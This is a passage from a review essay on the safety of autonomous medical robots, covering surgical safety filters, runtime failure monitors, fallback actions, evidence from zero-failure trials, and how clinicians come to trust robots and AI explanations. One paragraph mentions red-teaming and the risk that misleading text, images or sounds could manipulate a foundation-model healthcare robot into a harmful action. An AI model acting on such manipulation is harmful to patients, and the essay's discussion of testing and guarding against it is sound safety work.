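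### A safety filter around surgical policies

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter of this kind, the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, around three policies: one from reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations, one from imitation learning, and one that follows an explicit path.

The filter has to predict how a command will move the tool. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on demonstrations to do this, measured its largest errors, and tightened the barrier condition to allow for them. In the vessel example, if the predicted speed could be wrong by 1 millimetre a second, the filter would permit 5 instead of 6. Its spatial constraint keeps the tool out of a no-go zone, a sphere or cylinder that the researchers defined by hand. Its behavioural constraint keeps the robot close to positions from the demonstrations, where the network's predictions are most reliable.

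In simulation, the robot performed four tasks: reaching for a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze, and moving a block from one peg to another. The team tested each task with two shapes of no-go zone, for eight conditions in total, and ran 60 attempts per condition for each policy with and without the filter. The table gives the range across conditions.

| Policy | Entered the zone, no filter | Entered the zone, with filter | Finished safely, no filter | Finished safely, with filter |
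|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 50–98% | 0% | 0–50% | 55–100% |
| Imitation learning | 58–100% | 0–18% | 0–42% | 12–97% |
| Explicit path | 47–100% | 0–17% | 0–17% | 20–100% |

The filter clearly works, but the comparison overstates its benefit. The unfiltered policies had no information about the zones, so their violation rates were high mainly because the zones were in the way. A policy that had learned to avoid vessels would be a harder comparison. The paper also proves that a robot that starts safe will stay safe if the error bounds hold. Violations still occurred in up to 18% of attempts with the filter, so some assumption behind the proof must have failed in those attempts.

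Keeping the robot safe sometimes stopped it from finishing the task. The imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of attempts when there was no zone to avoid. With a zone and the filter, it finished safely in only 12% of attempts, and in more than four-fifths it stayed out of the zone but did not finish. It may have got stuck at the boundary. In surgery, someone would have to take over when the robot failed to finish.

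Hu and colleagues also tested the reinforcement learning policy on a physical da Vinci research robot. Over ten trials, the robot entered the no-go zone every time without the filter and never with it. In another test, the robot cut around a tumour in an artificial lung, and the filter made it leave the planned path to avoid a protected region. In a patient, such a detour would spare a blood vessel but could leave part of the tumour behind. The team wants future versions to find the no-go zones from camera images. The guarantee would then depend on a vision system that is probably opaque itself.

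### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A safety filter can prevent only the dangers that someone has defined beforehand. A runtime monitor instead checks for signs that the robot is in a situation it did not learn to handle, or that a task is going wrong.

Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, built a monitor for an exoskeleton that helps with walking and jogging. They trained seven networks to estimate the phase of the wearer's stride, using recordings of nine people on a treadmill. The networks tend to agree when a movement resembles the recordings and to disagree when it doesn't. The uncertainty score is the variance of their estimates, averaged over the two legs:

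$$\Psi = \frac{\text{Var}(l_1,\dots,l_7) + \text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}{2}$$

When the score exceeds a threshold, the exoskeleton stops assisting and lets the ankles move freely. The team set the threshold so that 99.5% of the scores from the treadmill recordings fell below it.

Three new users wore the device on an outdoor course with stairs, ramps, kerbs and benches. The monitor was right 87.6% of the time, compared with the 57% it would have scored by calling everything unfamiliar. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 89.3%. It recognised about 90% of unfamiliar movement, but withdrew help during about 16% of ordinary walking and jogging. It did worst on the stairs, at 71%. The stairs were unusually shallow and probably resembled the ramps in the training data.

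The exoskeleton withdrew assistance an average of 0.33 seconds after the wearer switched to an unfamiliar movement. Most of the delay came from smoothing the score over half a second to prevent false alarms. In 5 of these 11 switches, the wearer received badly timed torque for about 0.3 seconds, with an average peak of 17 newton-metres. Tourk and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar movement is not always dangerous and that the exoskeleton can handle a familiar one badly. They also expect that an impaired gait may register as unfamiliar, in which case the exoskeleton would withdraw assistance from the people who most need it.

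Disagreement between networks is a much weaker warning sign in surgery. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 320 failed and 80 successful attempts at four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. A monitor based on disagreement between three policies caught only 32% of the failures. A policy can be consistent and confident even when it is failing, for example when the needle is slipping out of the gripper.

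Their own monitor uses a network that has learned, from successful demonstrations, how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands. It raises an alarm when the actual image differs too much from that pattern. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful attempts, but with a fixed camera it caught only 46% of failures. It also did less well on failures that arose naturally (88%), which are the ones that matter in a hospital, than on those the researchers had induced (99%).

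A false-alarm rate of 2.5% per task adds up over an operation. If a gallbladder procedure has 17 tasks and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.975^{17} \approx 35\%$$

The monitor is also slow. It took 0.98 seconds on average to detect a failure, and a tool moving at 20 millimetres a second travels about 20 millimetres in that time. It took 3.4 seconds to detect that a needle had started in an unfamiliar position, though an unfamiliar starting position is less urgent than a slip.

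Huang and colleagues' monitor detects badly executed movements over a few moments, but it may not detect a well-executed movement at the wrong stage of the operation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic behaviour from failures in which the robot acts steadily but makes no progress, because a check for inconsistent commands misses these steady failures.

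### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safer to do. It might stop, hold still, withdraw or hand control to a person, but each of these can cause harm in the wrong situation.

Stopping is often safe while a surgical tool is moving through free space. But if the needle is halfway through intestine that moves with the patient's breathing, holding the tool still can tear the tissue, and withdrawing it could too. If an artery is already bleeding, the patient may be worse off if the robot waits than if it finishes placing the clip. Handing over to the surgeon works only if the surgeon is ready and knows what the robot has just done.

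Tourk and colleagues' fallback lets the joint move freely, which suits a healthy person in an ankle exoskeleton. They acknowledge that it is not safe for everyone, particularly people who depend on the assistance. A powered knee that goes slack under load lets its wearer fall, while one that stiffens in mid-swing can make the toes catch on the ground. The right fallback therefore depends on whether the foot is on the ground, but the alarm may have gone off because the system misjudged this.

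Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misread the situation and pulled over, usually the cautious choice, when it should have stayed where it was.

Some systems have to plan how to finish safely before they start. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only avoided hazards rarely let the robot complete the jump. With a second filter, which aimed for the far side, the robot often got across but could still fail on landing. The best filter allowed only actions after which the robot could still cross, land and stay upright. Similarly, an exoskeleton wearer may be safer if the device completes a step than if it stops halfway.

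### What a run of successes shows

The other way to justify using an opaque robot is to test it, as a reliabilist would, but a few successful tests are weak evidence that it is safe.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the calculation for a trial in which nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-\pi)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

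$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders, which gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%$$

Eight operations are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in three, though the robot's true rate may be far lower. The ten trials of the filtered policy on the physical da Vinci leave a failure rate of up to 26% possible. The 60 simulated attempts in each condition leave a rate of up to 5% possible, even where the filter prevented every violation.

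*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three", which drug safety specialists use for larger trials. If no failures occur in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. To show that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations, its developers therefore need about 3,000 operations without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails. A robot as widely used as the da Vinci could reach these numbers quickly, but with a new robot, the patients in those first few thousand operations would carry the risk.

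The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three thousand simulated operations on the same few anatomies are much weaker evidence than 3,000 operations on different patients, and a software update can make the old results irrelevant. The trials must also be able to reveal failures, and an operation on a gallbladder outside the body cannot reveal a bile leak that would appear days later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long.

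A safety filter can make testing more manageable by narrowing what developers need to test. If the filter reliably keeps the tool 2 millimetres from the model's estimate of the vessel's position, developers can concentrate on how often that estimate is wrong by more than 2 millimetres. They can measure this on recorded operations without putting anyone at risk. They still need recordings from many patients, because thousands of images from one operation are likely to share the same error.

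### Robots built on foundation models

Foundation models are large networks, trained on broad data, that can follow instructions in ordinary language. Robots built on them are harder to test because nobody can list every request such a robot might receive in a hospital. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that these robots need notions of safety that go beyond physical limits.

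Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, describes a proposal for checks throughout a healthcare robot's life. The proposal requires encryption, access controls and activity logs. It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds, and filters that examine the meaning of every input. These measures address the risk that someone could manipulate the robot into a wrong action gentle enough to stay within its force limits.

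Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose that a robot's authority to act should depend on what happens when it fails, as well as on how competent it is. They ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat the consequences, and whether the harm has a limit. The framework is conceptual, and they say it still needs empirical validation.

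These four criteria give sensible answers for the earlier examples, and none requires anyone to understand the policy. When the ankle exoskeleton mistimes its assistance, the monitor usually detects this within about a third of a second, the motor can stop at once, and the torque has a maximum, so a healthy wearer could reasonably let it act alone. When a robot cuts the wrong duct, the surgeon may not notice until later and cannot undo the cut, so the robot should need permission before cutting a duct, even if it performs the rest of the operation by itself.

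### Which hazards people can limit without understanding the policy

Premise 2 is false for some hazards. If a sensor can measure the dangerous quantity, experts know its safe limit, and the motors can respond in time, engineers can limit the hazard whatever the network does. Many of the injuries a therapy robot could cause can be limited this way. According to *HEalthcare Robotics' ONtology (HERON)*, the most relevant hazards of rehabilitation robots are excessive forces on soft tissue, bones and joints. Engineers can prevent many of these injuries by capping the force, which requires more knowledge of joints than of neural networks.

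| Hazard | What the safeguard depends on | Can people limit it without understanding the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy robot pulls too hard on an elbow | Force sensor and a known safe force | Yes |
| A tool enters a blood vessel | Accurate position of the vessel | Yes, within the accuracy of the anatomical model |
| An exoskeleton assists at the wrong moment | Monitor that recognises unfamiliar movement | Partly, after a delay |
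| A prosthetic knee gives way | Correct estimate of whether the foot is on the ground | Partly |
| A robot clips the wrong duct | Correct identification of the anatomy | No, limits on motion and force do not address it |

A limit on a single quantity may not be enough. In the earlier knee example, the faulty command was only 8 newton-metres, far below the motor's maximum of 90. No torque limit would have stopped it, because the same torque is correct when the leg is swinging. The engineers could forbid the swing settings whenever the shin carries weight, but this rule relies on the load sensor, whose misleading reading may have caused the error.

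The wrong duct is the hardest case because the robot can clip it perfectly while moving at a safe speed, gripping with a safe force and staying out of every forbidden region. The error is in identifying the tissue, which only the network does. Written rules about the order of steps, like those in the retinal injection and knee replacement systems, can stop a robot from cutting before it has clipped. But engineers need an explicit model of the procedure to write such rules, so the robot becomes more interpretable as the rules cover more of the task.

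Developers can also measure how often the network confuses the ducts, or require a surgeon to confirm the duct before the robot clips it. Neither requires understanding the network. But developers would need thousands of varied cases to show that such confusion is rare, and the surgeon may also mistake the duct.

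## How clinicians come to trust a robot

Having a surgeon confirm the duct before the robot clips it works as a safeguard only if the surgeon really checks. A surgeon who trusts the robot too much may glance at the screen and agree, while one who trusts it too little may take over a step the robot would have done better.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Trustworthiness is how dependably and safely a robot does its job, while trust is a person's attitude toward it. *Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems* (Stirling, Wu and Peng, 2024) uses the definition of trust from the human-factors researchers Lee and See (2004), which is the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the robot, checking it or switching it off. Acceptance is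 willingness to have the robot around at all. A therapist may accept a walking robot because it reduces the strain on their back, distrust its automatic settings, and rely only on the manual ones.

Lee and See describe three bases for trust: performance (what the system can do), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Interpretable design mainly helps people understand process, while trials and track records provide evidence of performance. A surgeon can therefore have good reason to trust a robot with a long track record, even if its workings are opaque. Understanding how a controller works can also lead an engineer to distrust it.

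Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current situation. Suppose a robot identifies the right tissue 98% of the time in a clear view and 70% of the time when there is bleeding. A surgeon who expects 90% throughout trusts it slightly too little in the clear view and far too much during bleeding, when errors matter most. Stirling and colleagues say that a user's trust should vary between scenarios.

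*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* provides a measured example of too much trust, from outside medicine. People judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. On two of the pairs the algorithm got wrong, people who trusted it and people who didn't had done equally well without help, averaging about 1.6 correct out of 2. When they saw the algorithm's wrong answers, the average fell to 1.06 for the 130 people who trusted it and to 1.33 for the 30 who didn't.

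Too little trust leads to disuse. Stirling and colleagues report that in industrial trials of exoskeletons, workers do not always use the device when they could. Low trust is one possible reason, but workers may also find the device uncomfortable or slow to put on.

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it or by observing their behaviour. Questionnaires differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares one in which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable with another in which they report whether its movements made them uneasy. Someone could rate a robot well on one and poorly on the other. People's behaviour can also differ from their answers, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) cites an experiment in which stated trust and actual reliance gave different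 results.

### What hospital staff, surgeons and therapists think

Few studies have directly assessed how much medical staff trust the robots they work with. In *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for such studies from 2015 to 2025 and found only three.

| Participants | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 doctors and nurses in the United States | NAO, a small humanoid that gave advice on decisions | Staff followed its advice about as often as a computer's; good advice raised trust in both |
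| Nursing clinic staff in Estonia, 20 before and 5 after two weeks of use | Temi, a mobile social robot | 55% called it trustworthy before and 60% after |
| 30 hospital and nursing-care staff in France | Miroki, a humanoid with an expressive face | Staff trusted it more when researchers introduced it as a character and made its face more expressive |

All three studies used their own questionnaires, in which staff marked their views on rating scales. The 60% in the Estonian result is three of five people, too few to show a change. In the French study, a hidden operator controlled the robot, and staff trusted it more because of its introduction and its face, neither of which improved its performance. That result is more worrying than encouraging, because a manufacturer could use the same methods to raise trust in an unreliable robot.

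Müller and colleagues recommend training, good advice from the robot and expressive cues, but they acknowledge that robots without faces can't use facial expressions. None of the three robots was surgical, so the review provides little evidence about whether a surgeon would let a robot cut.

Surgeons' views on autonomy are poorly documented. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that lack of transparency is the main barrier to adopting AI in spinal and cranial surgery. The finding covers AI in general, including programs that only analyse scans.

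*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* surveyed 1,221 people, who were more positive about semi-autonomous surgery than about fully autonomous surgery. The patients in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* feared that surgeons would come to depend on robots and lose the skill to take over after a malfunction. They also said that their surgeon's recommendation would be critical to their decision. If many patients decide this way, surgeons who wrongly trust a robot will pass that trust on to patients who cannot check whether it is justified.

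Therapists' concerns are more practical. For *The use of robotic upper limb therapy in routine clinical practice*, Flynn, Froude and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five occupational therapists and four physiotherapists who had used arm-training robots with stroke survivors. The discussions covered resources, knowledge, skills, beliefs about the consequences of using the robot, and the influence of other people. In *Physiotherapists’ User Acceptance of a Lower Limb Robotic Exoskeleton in Specialized Rehabilitation*, Hillkirk, Roaldsen and Johnsen (2025) list a lighter physical and psychological workload for therapists among the benefits of leg exoskeletons, and say that adoption depends largely on whether therapists accept them. These studies are mostly about acceptance. A therapist may not use a robot because nobody has time to set it up, and making its controller easier to understand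 would not change that.

### Clinicians and AI that only gives advice

Studies of software that advises clinicians are more detailed. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights. Clinicians can say what would raise their trust while still having little of it. The 79% figure is also self-reported, so testing whether understanding increases trust takes experiments that vary the explanation.

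Clinicians said they would trust AI much less for sicker patients. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust it, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Five clinicians who discussed a case of septic shock seemed to say the opposite. They were sceptical about AI for routine steps, such as the first dose of fluids, and more open to it for complicated ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they were thinking about usefulness, because experts need little help with routine decisions. Darla and colleagues used mock alerts and hypothetical patients, so the study shows only what clinicians expect to do.

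Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff a mock-up of a program that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. Clinicians looked first at the measurements they already used, the amount of virus in the blood and the CD4 immune cell count, and compared the program's risk level with their own. One said they would probably open the explanation only if the program disagreed with them. Another, who said they distrusted AI, would consider using the program after running it alongside their normal practice.

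Clinicians save time by reading a program's explanations only when they disagree with it, but they then miss cases where both make the same mistake. For example, a surgeon and a robot might both misidentify a bile duct.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a program that suggests one of four treatments. The psychologists first considered what the program might be good for, then tried to understand how it reached its suggestions, then weighed its uncertainty, and finally decided when they would rely on it. Once they trusted it, disagreeing with the program made them pause but did not destroy their trust.

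Much of the psychologists' trust in the program came from its agreement with their own judgments. One said this agreement increased their trust, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. The psychologists formed this trust before seeing any figures on the program's accuracy, although they wanted such evidence before using it in practice. The explanations helped in one case by pointing to a patient's answer about a phobia that several of them had overlooked. Even so, they would let the program send clear cases to an interview but not reject anyone.

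Several of these habits could carry over to robots. A surgeon can compare their own judgement with STAR's suture plan or SRT-H's next instruction. A surgical robot could also display its intended next step while the surgeon operates by hand, so that the team could count disagreements without risk to the patient. Surgeons might reasonably let a robot hold a camera long before they let it cut. The main difference is the harm a mistake can do. A psychologist can think about a bad suggestion and then ignore it, but a surgeon may disagree with a cut only after the robot has made it.

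### How trust changes with experience

Clinicians' trust often starts with training and colleagues. Of the 22 clinicians in Darla and colleagues' survey who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. Interviewees disliked online courses and preferred to learn from "super users", colleagues with extra training who can answer questions on the ward. A colleague's enthusiasm is limited evidence, though, because even a surgeon who has seen a robot succeed 20 times in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of 14%, by the calculation for runs of successes.

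Using a robot or seeing it demonstrated can raise trust quickly. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* describes a wearable robot that helps a person grip objects. Participants' average trust rose from 69% before they wore it to 86% after the first use, and every participant's score increased. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery*, the share of people who felt reassured by a surgical robot rose from 61.3% to 81.9% after a live demonstration. A single demonstration can correct misconceptions about a robot, but it can't show how often the robot fails.

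Errors can reduce trust even when they do little damage. In the gripping study, participants' trust fell significantly even though they recovered from most of the robot's errors and did not drop significantly more objects, take significantly longer or report a significantly heavier workload. How the robot behaves after an error also affects trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that after failed grasps, people trusted a robot more if it showed that it knew it had failed. Partial awareness worked about as well as full awareness.

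But the effect of errors isn't consistent. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after failures, which surprised the researchers. None of these experiments involved surgery, so they don't establish how a surgeon would react to SRT-H's frequent self-corrections. A surgeon might take the corrections as a sign of competence or as a sign that the robot often makes mistakes. To judge how far to trust the robot, the surgeon would need to know how often it fails to notice a mistake.

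Clinicians are more willing to try a system if they can override it. Darla and colleagues' interviewees described their attitude as "trust, but verify", and 10 of the 11 preferred an alert that let them opt in to a recommendation over one that made them opt out.

Clinicians also think about who will be blamed if something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' study, staff who prescribe drugs worried more about liability and decision-making authority, while those in support and coordination roles tended to start with more trust. Cho and colleagues say that humans remain legally and ethically responsible for an operation, however much the technology assists. A surgeon who expects to answer for the robot's mistakes has reason to check its work, but may also refuse a robot that would injure fewer patients. The public may divide the blame differently. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an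 experiment on AI in facial surgery, predicts that people will shift responsibility from the surgeon toward the AI's developer as autonomy increases, but the experiment has no results yet.

### The wearer's trust

Someone wearing a robot feels its errors directly. Stirling and colleagues cite evidence that people can notice when an ankle exoskeleton's timing is off by as little as 2.8% of a stride, or about 30 milliseconds in a 1.1-second stride. They contrast the wearer with someone supervising a separate robot, who may miss an error altogether. The wearer is also less free to respond, because they have to correct the device with their own muscles, while a nurse can step around a robot that moves the wrong way.

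In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics*, Wu and Stirling tested how many errors people tolerate. Twenty-two able-bodied adults walked on a treadmill in powered ankle exoskeletons that randomly withheld assistance on a set share of strides. After each trial, they rated the device from 1 to 5.

| Strides without assistance | Predictability | Likelihood of using it again |
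|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 2.14 |

Both average ratings fell below the middle of the scale at an error rate between 2% and 5%. Tourk and colleagues, who built the ankle exoskeleton that switches itself off during unfamiliar movements, describe this as a loss of trust, although the survey did not ask about trust. The error rates also understate the disruption, because after each missed stride the device gave 50% of its normal torque on the next stride and 80% on the one after. At the 5% setting, 15 errors in 300 strides could therefore weaken or remove assistance on up to 45 strides, or 15% of the total.

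This creates a problem for safety monitors. Tourk and colleagues' monitor withdrew help during about 16% of ordinary walking and jogging. These interruptions differed from those on the treadmill, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a cautious monitor could make a device feel unreliable. A wearer who expects the help to disappear may stiffen their muscles in advance. In University of Michigan Robotics' *Even robots make mistakes*, Stirling says that a system meant to reduce effort fails if its user works harder.

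Wu and Stirling found that participants mostly kept the same step length and width at every error rate, so developers who measure only these might not notice that wearers are losing confidence. Stirling and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the wearer's muscles oppose the motor, and recording where people choose to use the device. Someone might wear an exoskeleton on pavements but take it off for hiking trails, which could reflect well-calibrated trust.

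Safety concerns vary with the device. According to *SRL Proxemics* (2026), the main concerns with exoskeletons are physical because the devices are so closely coupled to the body, whereas a robotic prosthesis can move independently of the user's own limbs and raise fears of unpredictable movement. Patients also depend on the people around them. In *Acceptability of Overground Wearable Powered Exoskeletons for People with Spinal Cord Injury*, users valued therapists who gave advice, paid attention to their needs and established a sense of trust. That support matters even more for people who cannot feel their legs, because they may miss a mistimed push that the treadmill volunteers would notice.

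### Why supervision weakens

Supervising a robot that rarely fails is hard because people's attention drifts when little happens. Suppose a robot needs a surgeon's intervention once in 200 operations, and the autonomous part of each operation lasts an hour. The surgeon has to watch for 200 hours to catch one event that may last a few seconds. People also learn from each uneventful hour to expect no consequences from looking away.

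A surgeon who operates by hand stays attentive partly because each movement requires a decision and they see the result at once. A surgeon who only watches a robot loses that feedback. When an alarm sounds, they first have to work out what the robot has done, what it was about to do and what state the tissue is in. They may also have had less recent practice at the step they now have to finish, as the patients feared.

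More reliable robots can make the problem worse. If the failure rate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, the surgeon is right to trust the robot more, but will probably be even less prepared when it does fail. Calibrated trust therefore doesn't guarantee good supervision. An interpretable plan doesn't either, because it can't help a surgeon who has stopped looking at the screen. Premise 1 requires people to notice failures in time, and in long procedures that depends as much on how the surgeon's job is arranged as on the type of model the robot uses.

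### Interfaces for monitoring a robot

Cho and colleagues review interfaces that could help surgeons check what a robot senses, plans and does.

| Design | What it offers the surgeon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty display | An indication of where the match between scan and patient is reliable | The software can be confident and wrong |
| Augmented reality | The planned path or hidden anatomy, drawn over the view of the patient | A wrong match puts the drawing in the wrong place |
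| Motion preview | A simulation of the next movement before the robot makes it | The movement can look right and be aimed at the wrong tissue |
| Confidence-based control | A robot that acts less independently when it is unsure | The surgeon has to be ready to take over |

The evidence for these designs is mixed. Augmented-reality displays have helped people align three-dimensional images, but matching a flat X-ray to a three-dimensional scan is harder. When Cho and colleagues tested ways of displaying this match for robotic spine surgery, people could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the match reliably. Automating the check doesn't fully solve the problem, since one automatic method failed in more than 6% of cases. Proposals for surgical AI that provides explanations or uncertainty estimates remain largely conceptual.

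People can learn to read a display of uncertainty. The psychologists in Kelly and colleagues' study confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they understood a chart in which a wide shape meant the program was unsure. A surgeon would have to read such a chart while also watching the tissue, and the chart would not help when nobody was looking at it.

Another approach is to involve the surgeon in the robot's decisions. In STAR's operations on pigs, the operator had to approve each firing of the needle, which drew their attention back to the tissue at the moment of greatest risk. With too many approvals, however, the operator would start pressing the button out of habit. A robot that removes gallbladders could instead have the surgeon mark the cystic duct on the screen before it reveals its own choice, so that the surgeon has to judge independently. If the two choices didn't match,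 the robot would stop before doing any harm.

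## What explanations do to clinicians' judgement

A surgical robot that shows which duct it is about to clip could also explain its choice, for instance by colouring the parts of the camera image that most affected it. The explanation is useful if it makes the surgeon more likely to stop the robot when it has picked the wrong duct, without causing too many interruptions when it has picked the right one. To find out whether an explanation does this, researchers have to compare what people decide when the software is right with what they decide when it is wrong, rather than just ask surgeons how much they trust the robot.

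### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In a common type of experiment, clinicians answer a question alone, see the software's advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{switched to the right answer}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

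$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

A clinician who always follows the software scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, while one who never follows it scores the reverse.

Explanations can raise clinicians' trust in software and make their decisions worse. Suppose clinicians make 100 yes-or-no decisions with software that is right 80 times, first without explanations and then with them on similar cases.

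| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

With explanations, the clinicians accept 80 of the 100 pieces of advice, which happens to match the software's accuracy. Their trust therefore looks well calibrated on average, although they accept 12 of the 20 wrong answers. The effect also depends on the software's accuracy, so the same explanation can help in one experiment and harm in another. If clinicians followed right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, explanations would improve the total once the software was right more than about 89% of the time.

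### Reviews of trust and performance

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* and found only 10 that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. The evidence for a rise is weak because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. Among the five studies that found a rise, one surveyed ten doctors and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

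Reviews differ on whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of those studies tested whether explanations changed performance, which improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies.

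Part of the difference may come from what the studies compared. In one experiment that the imaging review counts as a success, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of cases correctly without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore added less than one percentage point. A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI assistance improved people's performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further.

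### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In this American experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

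Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see them with a heatmap of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model. The predictions came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for three others. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

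| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is still possible, but the result rules out full protection.

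The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80, which might have alerted an engineer looking for faults. Most clinicians apparently did not use this clue, perhaps because, as Jabbour suggests, they first have to understand what a heatmap means. Rudin hoped that an explanation would expose a network reading the word "portable" on an X-ray. That hope is therefore more realistic for developers than for the staff treating a patient.

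### Citations, written reasoning and a simulated bedside

Newer experiments test explanations in words, which are easier to read than heatmaps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

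Overall, adoption was 64.3% and resistance 64.6%, but both depended heavily on the citations.

| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

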